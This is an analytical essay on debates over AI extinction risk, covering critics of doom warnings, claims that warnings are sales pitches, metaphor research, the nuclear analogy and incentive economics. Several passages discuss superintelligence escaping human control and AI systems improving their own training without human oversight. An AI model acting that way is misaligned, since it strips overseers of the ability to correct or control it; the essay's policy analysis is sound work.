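Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the objection that applies most directly to comparisons with asteroids. In remarks quoted by IT Brief, he said that starting from the destruction of humanity "completely diverts attention away from human agency". In his view, people who start there pretend that the machine itself will cause the problems. Mueller could be right about this even if nobody profited from the warnings. His objection applies much more to the 2023 statement, which named no company, than to Coxon, who accused two companies by name.

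Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, is more concerned with power. Speaking to Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does, and that the people giving the warning are the good guys. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused technology leaders of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Lazar and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, warning against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire" and also be trusted as the firefighters.

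Gebru's account fits an executive who warns of disaster and then asks for a leading role in preventing it, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news coverage. Ball, a science writer, took up her complaint in Prospect. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and thought they had assumed that the people making the technology know best. In his view, the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

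Bender and Ball have a point, because a forecast of extinction depends on how governments, armies and companies will behave, and training language models does not make anyone an expert on that. But insiders also describe the current state of their own companies. Hubinger was in a good position to know when he wrote that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet. Journalists could reasonably doubt his 10% estimate and still report the lack of a plan as news.

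Other critics revived the distraction objection, which Tegmark had listed as an excuse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that when we are offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, we are expected to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

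Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present problems. Participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Swiss digitalization initiative, and numbered 10,800 in total, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Even after dramatic warnings, participants remained very concerned about current harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically distract from present ones.

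That is good evidence about readers, but the experiments did not study legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan applies the distraction argument to governments. He points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on very large models, and that Britain built a taskforce around extreme and hypothetical risks. He does not show that those governments would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers under algorithmic management.

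People who do fear extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern. However, the test preceded Coxon's posts, and the public reaction to those suggests that a warning of extinction can spread widely when it comes from an insider who has just resigned.

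### Critics who expect extinction if building continues

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes the catastrophe conditional on people building superintelligence, and the book's argument doesn't assume that superintelligence would arrive otherwise.

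*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, so it would not be enough for the most careful company to win the race. It also argues that companies are likely to be careless, because cutting corners is often profitable. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and is still a giant in its industry. Boeing is too, though its managers knew about and downplayed a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight controls, and two crashes killed 346 people.

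Yudkowsky and Soares use cars and aircraft to show how companies behave, but they object when an AI company uses them to describe the danger of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress to think of near-future AI models as powerful and useful machines, like cars or airplanes, that can be lethal if people design them badly or misuse them. Amodei has also put the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison disingenuous coming from someone who believes that. Companies choose to build cars and aircraft, but when one crashes, the survivors can investigate and improve the next design. A comparison can therefore emphasize human choices and still greatly understate the danger.

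David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues that superintelligence is not inevitable. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said that AI executives are frightened of what they are building and would like someone to step in and defuse the race, but generally do not believe anyone can. He thinks they are wrong. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of energy, and if nobody could get them, the race could not continue anywhere near its present pace.

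O'Sullivan, who regards superintelligence as largely a myth that serves the industry, rejects inevitability just as firmly. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He and Krueger would disagree about almost everything a superintelligence might do, but they agree that its builders have presented a decision as inevitable.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

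The writer Cory Doctorow says that people who repeat stories about how dangerous AI products are help the companies selling them "raise more investment capital". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the fullest version of this claim. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at valuations around a trillion dollars. He argues that they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify such prices, and that saying AI could wipe out civilization makes it sound that powerful. It also makes AI sound capable of routine office work.

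Coxon had anticipated this and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a sincere and accurate warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. This is sensible, and it also means that the sales-pitch claim, even if true, is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

A motive affects how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning impresses investors. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% before hearing the warning should still put it at 5% afterward. Dropping to zero would be a mistake, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. The estimate has to rest on other grounds, such as how the systems behave in tests and what people with no stake in the companies think. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he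 could speak more freely about the dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

Serazio does not measure whether warnings actually raise money. He notes that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But AI products also improved enormously in those years, and investors would have noticed the improvement without any warning. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare how investors responded to claims that AI was powerful with how they responded to claims that it was powerful and might kill everyone.

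The second kind of claim may not sell better. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies told viewers that AI could organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. This suggests that their advertisers see little value in talking about extinction, though investors may respond differently from consumers. A company that says its product could end civilization also gives politicians a reason to ban it, as Sanders promptly proposed.

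The claim that companies' warnings are self-serving can also become impossible to test. Gebru told Duran that the companies were amplifying the rhetoric to help them sell shares and win defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Either might be true, but if a warning counts as self-serving whether a company goes ahead with a share sale or holds back, neither decision could count against the claim.

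Krueger told the Canadian committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call fear of extinction a corporate stunt, because researchers were worried decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The dates support him. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remarks on a technological "singularity" a colleague recalled in 1958, and to I. J. Good in the 1960s. Yudkowsky was writing about it long before there was a product to sell, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds it suspicious that the subject returned to the news just as the companies were preparing to sell shares, but grants that these fears partly motivated many of their founders.

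The history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't show how they use it now. Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and O'Sullivan's main complaint is that an idea from internet philosophy became a boardroom strategy. Gebru adds that rich men were helping to spread the fear well before the current boom. In 2015, the year Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, she asked him why he worried about AI when there was climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

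### What "people build it" leaves open

Benthall gives the formula *R* = *H* × *E* × *V* for risk, where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Knowing that people build AI is useful for identifying who could change *H*, but it doesn't give us a number for any of the three, and *H* might still be tiny or close to one.

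In the dispute over *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, neither side denies that people build AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, and that speculative risks deserve a low priority.

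The two groups also worry about different people. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people who use AI, such as criminals, terrorists, repressive governments and employers. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise fears people using AI to oppress and kill others much more than he fears the AI itself. Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the people who build AI, even if they and their customers mean well. Each group can accuse the other of overlooking human responsibility.

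Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to make society more resilient to harm, wherever it comes from. They would improve spam filters and browser security to counter AI-written phishing emails, and screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against bioweapons. They want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders have it too. They oppose policies that limit who can obtain it, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a single barrier failed.

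*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, objects to restricting what companies may release, partly because the burden falls on firms whose tools someone else might misuse rather than on the people who misuse them. That objection is reasonable if the danger comes from users. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI could be dangerous without anyone misusing it, and better spam filters would not help. They want world leaders to end what they call a suicide race, and Krueger wants to cut off the supply of chips.

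This disagreement is partly factual. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, since the techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Krueger says chips are the bottleneck. Both could be partly right, because a rival might need few chips to copy last year's model but many to build next year's.

Not everyone fits into one camp. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why anyone is giving ruthless private companies such power over the future. Lazar and colleagues called for a democratic decision on whether to create superintelligence, which Krueger would presumably welcome.

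Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge what could go wrong if they have misjudged the danger. They write that encouraging open models would help to govern AI if it is a normal technology, but might unleash a superintelligence that nobody can control. Restrictions might contain a superintelligence, but they would make the ordinary dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, but they list measures that should help in either case, including early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

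## The case against relying on any single comparison

Asteroids and cigarettes each resemble AI in some ways. But whoever picks one of these comparisons also picks which facts about AI to discuss, often before giving any reason for the choice.

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, explains that a metaphor highlights some features of its subject and hides others. If we call AI development a race, for example, we think about speed and may forget about safety. Policies that promise a quick win then start to look sensible before anyone has argued for them, and their opponents have to argue against the metaphor as well as the policies.

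### How an analogy works

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) breaks analogical reasoning into steps. We recall a familiar case, match its parts to the parts of a new one, and infer that the two are alike in other ways. To make a prediction, we reason that because a past situation led to a certain outcome, a similar situation today will lead to a similar outcome. President Truman reasoned this way in July 1950, when he urged Congress to send troops to defend South Korea against the North. He said the lesson of the 1930s was that appeasement leads to more aggression and finally to war.

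A comparison is good when the parts of the two cases are related in the same way, even if the cases look nothing alike. A chatbot doesn't resemble a cigarette, but tobacco companies made money from a product that harmed people, so they had a reason to dispute the evidence of harm. An AI company that profits from a harmful product has the same reason. A more striking likeness can be less useful. Software and viruses can both copy themselves, but viruses can't plan ahead, so the comparison doesn't help us judge whether an AI could.

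The prediction is the hardest part to check because the new outcome has not happened yet. We can only look for evidence that the causes in the old case are also present in the new one.

Forecasters who use statistics face a similar difficulty, which they call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a forty-year-old woman who smokes and cycles to work will die within ten years. The estimate will depend on whether the insurer uses the death rate for forty-year-old women, for smokers or for cyclists. A narrower class fits her better but contains fewer people, and the class that fits her perfectly contains only her, so it provides no death rate. Insurers at least have enough records to study how smoking and exercise combine to affect death rates, whereas people forecasting the effects of AI have only a handful of past cases and don't agree on which of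 them count.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) puts AI in three classes at once. If AI is like nuclear technology, we should expect a small chance of irreversible catastrophe. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, we should expect long-run growth after a painful period of lost jobs. If it is the next stage of computing after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, we should expect falling prices and a few dominant companies.

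Makrehchi also uses a much broader class, which includes the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492). Societies eventually absorbed all of these shocks, and Makrehchi expects AI to be governable too in its typical effects, though perhaps not in its worst ones. But only survivors can draw up such a list. The Columbian Exchange looks like a shock that the world absorbed if we follow the fortunes of Europe, but many societies in the Americas did not absorb it. The same event supports a far grimmer forecast if we instead class AI with encounters between a people and a much more powerful newcomer, such as Stuart Russell's imaginary aliens.

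### How much a comparison changes people's minds

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant comparisons influence people's judgment. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked people for advice on an invented international crisis. The description contained incidental reminders of either the Second World War or Vietnam. People reminded of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those reminded of Vietnam.

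Ghilani and colleagues tried something similar with real events. In their first two studies, 132 students in Belgium and 392 people in Britain read that either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or the conciliatory Munich Agreement of 1938 had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read a made-up news article in which the United States had been either tough or conciliatory with Iran over its nuclear programme. The researchers expected people to be more pessimistic when the American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. Two further studies used the fight against Islamic State and the Catalan independence referendum.

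The results varied, and the combined effect was tiny, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. Suppose we randomly paired people whose history lesson matched the present case with people whose lesson did not. In about 52 of every 100 pairs, the person with the matching lesson would be more convinced that history was about to repeat itself, compared with 50 if the lesson made no difference. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the figure would be about 57. If that pattern is real, it matters for AI, because most people know little about how companies build advanced systems and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

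The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the others wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and poor schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

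In a second experiment, with 253 people, the two versions differed by a single word and the gap was almost as large, at 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a paragraph without the metaphor, and also when another experiment put the metaphor in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. In later experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

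In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) questioned the original studies. Those studies had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had changed people's minds. The text participants read also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit either metaphor and might have reinforced it. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and wrote another set of texts without the supporting phrases. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people.

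None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average number of enforcement policies among each person's two favourites was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called it a virus and 1.10 when it called it simply a problem. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

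In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) blamed the classification of one of the five policies on offer, developing neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. People asked in 2011 had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new group in 2014 placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the reform side and combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with their new data, for a total of 876 people. Enforcement was now the first choice of 34.0% of those who had read about a beast and 29.6% of those who had read about a virus.

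The new ratings are a fair reason to reclassify the policy, but it is easier to find an effect when you can decide how to count the answers after seeing them. Under the old classification, the combined data showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. A further experiment in the reply is more persuasive because it left out neighbourhood watch and offered 521 people a choice between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25.

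A single metaphor at the start of a short text therefore probably changes the answers of four to eight people in a hundred, though it may change none. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor mattered about twice as much as whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat. But when participants in their 2015 work chose between patrols and education, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points, nearly three times the difference between the metaphors.

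Experiments on AI give a similar impression. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages to read about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the texts used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and half avoided it. The researchers measured thirteen opinions, including whether humans might lose control of AI and who is responsible when it causes harm. On twelve of them, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions, and on the thirteenth it was inconclusive.

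Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which warned that it might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society. They also had less faith in safety testing, but the questions about testing differed before and after, so that change is harder to interpret. Their views of developers' responsibility for harm hardly changed, which is some evidence against Milton Mueller's claim that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from human agency. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style. A comparison with nuclear weapons is partly content, because it makes a claim about how much damage AI could do.

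None of these experiments tests whether comparing AI to an asteroid or a cigarette changes the policies people support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, and found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. So even if a comparison changed the minds of a few people in a hundred, most would probably still want regulation.

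People already have their own comparisons before anyone offers them one. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 main types. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less and be less willing to use it. The metaphor may not have caused the distrust, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

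### Fifty-five analogies and five stages of policy

Reading one word in an online survey is very different from working for years in a ministry whose name, staff and laws all assume a particular comparison. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a parrot), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what they use it for (a judge, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). Each raises different questions for a government. Officials who think of AI as a product will consider safety standards, but may overlook dangers that arise during development. Officials who think of it as a black box will worry that nobody understands it, and may forget that people decided what went into it.

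Maas argues that comparisons influence policy at five stages, beginning with invention. Engineers and investors kept believing in electric vehicles through a bad period for the industry partly because people had started calling them computers on wheels. In the Soviet Union of the 1950s, official philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as aids to human thought instead of trying to build thinking machines.

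At the next stage, comparisons influence research into a technology's effects. Lawyers became more willing to study software once they could see a program as similar to a legal text. Comparisons then affect which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines by focusing on the terrible injuries these weapons caused, but similar campaigns against "killer robots" have been less successful.

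At the fourth stage, comparisons influence which solutions policymakers consider. Early debates about nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons to asbestos and genetically modified crops, which suggest very different remedies. The fifth stage is writing laws and applying them in court. An American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. The company behind a chatbot may be able to claim some of that protection if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for what the chatbot writes if the court sees it as producing its own content.

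These cases show more lasting effects than any of the experiments, but they are weaker evidence that the comparison was the cause. For example, the US military described the internet for more than a decade as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land, sea and air. Maas links this to the creation of a separate Cyber Command, but officers who already wanted one had good reason to adopt a word that made it sound necessary. The evidence is better for the courts, because judges explain their decisions in writing and often name the earlier case they are following.

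### The nuclear comparison worked through

Nuclear weapons do not closely resemble either asteroids or cigarettes. People built them, but governments paid for them and the public could never buy them. They could also kill millions of people within hours, whereas cigarettes kill over decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI.

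The writers in Hatz's review generally agree on what AI and nuclear technology have in common. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could change the balance of power between countries and cause harm on a vast scale. The writers also largely agree on the differences. AI is software, which is easy to copy and hard to inspect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI is changing faster and has uses throughout the economy. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

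Listing the similarities and differences does not settle whether the comparison is a good one, because different conclusions depend on different features.

| Lesson for AI | Nuclear precedent | What it depends on | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an international inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors can find the dangerous activity | Mostly not |
| Control the supply of advanced chips | Controls on uranium and plutonium | Builders need a scarce physical input | Partly |
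| Threaten to sabotage a rival's project | Mutual assured destruction | Each side can see what the other is doing | Doubtful |
| Don't try to lock in one country's lead | Failure of the Baruch Plan in the 1940s | Rivals distrust a plan that favours the leader | Yes |
| Don't leave safety work until the last moment | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Secrets leak to rivals | Probably |

The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" depends most on features of nuclear technology that AI does not share. Nuclear inspectors look for physical material in known places, while an AI model is a file that someone can copy to another computer. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules, so an agency modeled exactly on it might not work well even if the technologies were more alike. Most works that discuss the proposal stress these limits, and several suggest combining features of different institutions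 instead.

Others look for a part of AI that does resemble uranium, such as advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. One author in the review thinks that if inspectors concentrated on chips, an AI agreement might be no harder to verify than the nuclear agreements that succeeded. But chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and controlling them does little good once someone has released a trained model. David Krueger's plan to cut off the supply of chips therefore rests on a partial match, and it is more promising for preventing the next generation of models than for recalling the present one.

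Some strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries would deter each other from trying to dominate through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure needed to build it. A nuclear attack is impossible to miss, so the threat to retaliate is easy to understand. But to stop a rival from building superintelligence, a country would have to notice that the rival was getting close, and it might not find out in time. Like inspection, the proposal therefore depends on being able to observe a rival's progress, which is hard to do with AI.

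In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country that is behind in AI could suspect the same of an agreement to freeze every country at its present level. This lesson applies even though AI is software, because it has little to do with physics.

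Hatz concludes that critics who point to the differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss much of the comparison's value. The comparison gives researchers theories of deterrence and arms control to adapt. It shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI, sometimes because AI is different. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy.

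This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the lessons still depend on how similar the nuclear case is to AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if the reasons for it still apply. The 1940s also show that governments can consider an idea as ambitious as giving up a powerful technology to an international body, but those governments decided not to do it. And because there was only one nuclear age, nobody can say how often the same decisions would have led to the same result.

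### If comparison is unavoidable

An obvious objection is that we can't think about something new without comparisons. Maas doesn't argue against using them, and doubts that we can avoid them. "Artificial intelligence" is itself a comparison with the human mind. Replacing a vivid word with a plain one doesn't make the language neutral either. In their reply to Steen and colleagues, Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that calling crime a "problem" instead of a "beast" also changes how vivid and alarming it sounds. People who say they reason about AI from the facts alone may not have noticed which comparison they are using.

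Maas goes further and suggests that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Even if that is true, people can still draw wrong conclusions from an analogy. For example, government inspectors who looked for dangerous AI models the way they look for centrifuges would miss most of the models.

One remedy is to use several comparisons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deliberately uses only one, nuclear weapons. It accepts that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties also hold useful lessons, but argues that including them would break up a short argument meant to prompt action. Relying on one comparison is reasonable in a paper urging researchers to get involved, but it would be a poor way to design a treaty.

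Using several comparisons may also lead to contradictory policies. Makrehchi treats nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and computing as complementary, with strict rules for the extreme dangers and ordinary ones for everything else. But the nuclear comparison supports tightly restricting powerful models, while the computing one supports letting them spread. A government cannot do both when the same model is useful and dangerous, and a compromise might produce rules that are burdensome but too weak to prevent a disaster.

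We would do better to ask what evidence would show which comparison fits. Makrehchi proposes several tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. They include whether AI systems are materially improving their own training without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports are reducing harm, and whether shortages of computing power and energy still limit progress. The first possibility looks much less hypothetical now that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

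The order in which people read the comparison and the facts may matter too. In the 2011 crime experiments, the metaphor had no effect when it came after the facts. That was a single result with fewer than 200 people, but a writer loses nothing by describing what an AI system can do before comparing it to anything.

Listing the differences between the two cases also helps, provided we then ask which ones the conclusion depends on. We can test this by changing one feature of the familiar case and checking whether the conclusion still follows. A 10% chance of extinction would still deserve a response if people had built Max Tegmark's asteroid. But if some governments and companies expected to become rich when it arrived, we could no longer assume that rivals would work together to deflect it.

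## Incentives: who profits while the danger grows

An asteroid on course for the Earth would have no owner and no customers. Governments might still do too little about it, because each could hope that another would pay. A company that builds something dangerous may also do too little about the danger, because it keeps the earnings while most of the possible harm falls on other people.

In economic terms, asteroid defence is a *public good*. It benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so people tend to provide too little of it. The harm from a dangerous product is largely an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity causing it.

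### One expected loss, two failures

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 units.

Suppose a defence that removes the danger of an asteroid strike costs 200, and the world consists of 100 equal countries that would each gain 10 from it. The world should buy the defence, because the total gain is 1,000. But no country will spend 200 alone to gain 10. If they split the bill, each would pay 2 and gain 10, but each would do better still by leaving the other 99 to pay.

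Suppose a firm worth 500 can gain 50 from an activity with the same 1% chance of the same disaster. Even if a court made it pay for the damage, it could not lose more than it is worth. Its expected loss is therefore 5, so it expects to come out 45 ahead and proceeds.

| Decision | Who decides | Gain they count | Cost they count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy asteroid defence | One country alone | 10 | 200 | Doesn't buy |
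| Buy asteroid defence | All 100 countries together | 1,000 | 200 | Buy |
| Start the risky activity | The firm | 50 | 5 | Goes ahead |
| Start the risky activity | Everyone affected | 50 | 1,000 | Don't start |

The firm would go ahead at any risk below 10%, where its own expected loss reaches 50 and the expected loss to everyone reaches 10,000. It would also turn down cheap precautions, such as a safeguard that cost 20 and halved the original 1% risk, because this would reduce the firm's expected loss by only 2.5, even though it would reduce the world's by 500.

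The two problems also differ in who will resist a solution. Nobody loses if the countries agree to buy asteroid defence. The firm loses 45 if someone stops its activity, so it has reason to spend up to 45 on lawyers, lobbyists and favourable research. Opposing the firm is itself a public good, since each country would gain 10 from stopping it but would rather another country did the work.

The asteroid problem becomes much easier if one country stands to bear a quarter of the loss. That country would gain 250 from the defence, so it would pay the whole 200 even if nobody else contributed. A large company is a less reliable solution to the AI problem, because the firm would have to be worth more than 5,000, ten times its value in the example, before a 1% risk of losing everything outweighed a gain of 50.

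### Who pays for asteroid defence

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across by 2020. For the next five years the search received less than $4 million a year. That was less than NASA's travel budget for headquarters staff, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. About a decade later NASA was spending $150 million a year on planetary defence but had no chance of meeting the deadline.

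In September 2022, NASA's DART test crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and changed its path. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) put the cost of the test at $324.5 million. By then, Congress was giving planetary defence $55 million a year more than NASA had asked for.

Most of NASA's planetary defence money now goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. In the 2024 financial year, the telescope received $255.7 million of the $296.7 million spent (NASA 2025). For 2026, the White House proposed cutting planetary science by nearly a third from its 2024 level but slightly increasing planetary defence. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress then gave the telescope $300 million, $34 million more than requested. A committee bill for 2027 would give it another $283.7 million, according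 to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026).

Astronomers have found most of the most dangerous asteroids. Based on the counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), they had found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across (874, with about 50 thought to remain) and about 45% of those larger than 140 metres (11,373, with about 14,000 thought to remain). ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* estimates that astronomers have found only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres wide, which could devastate a region. Large asteroids are also the easiest to see, so the higher percentage found does not prove that governments tried harder to find them.

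In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, acknowledged that most mid-sized asteroids had not yet been found. The Washington Times (2026) added that nobody currently has a way to deflect one. Sagan and Ostro did not want a deflection system built because it could be misused, so the lack of one is not necessarily neglect.

This record fits the example with one large country. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* says that NASA's programme protects everyone on the planet for a tiny share of the federal budget. Other countries get that protection whether or not they contribute. The early delay came from lack of interest, and once Congress became interested, there was no asteroid industry to oppose it.

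### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, car engines tended to knock, meaning the fuel burned unevenly and wasted power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Within a decade the profits were ten times that, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005).

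Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. One official advised against a government study because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the surgeon general asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously, though "no actual experimental data has been taken". *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's study of the controversy, describes this correspondence. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

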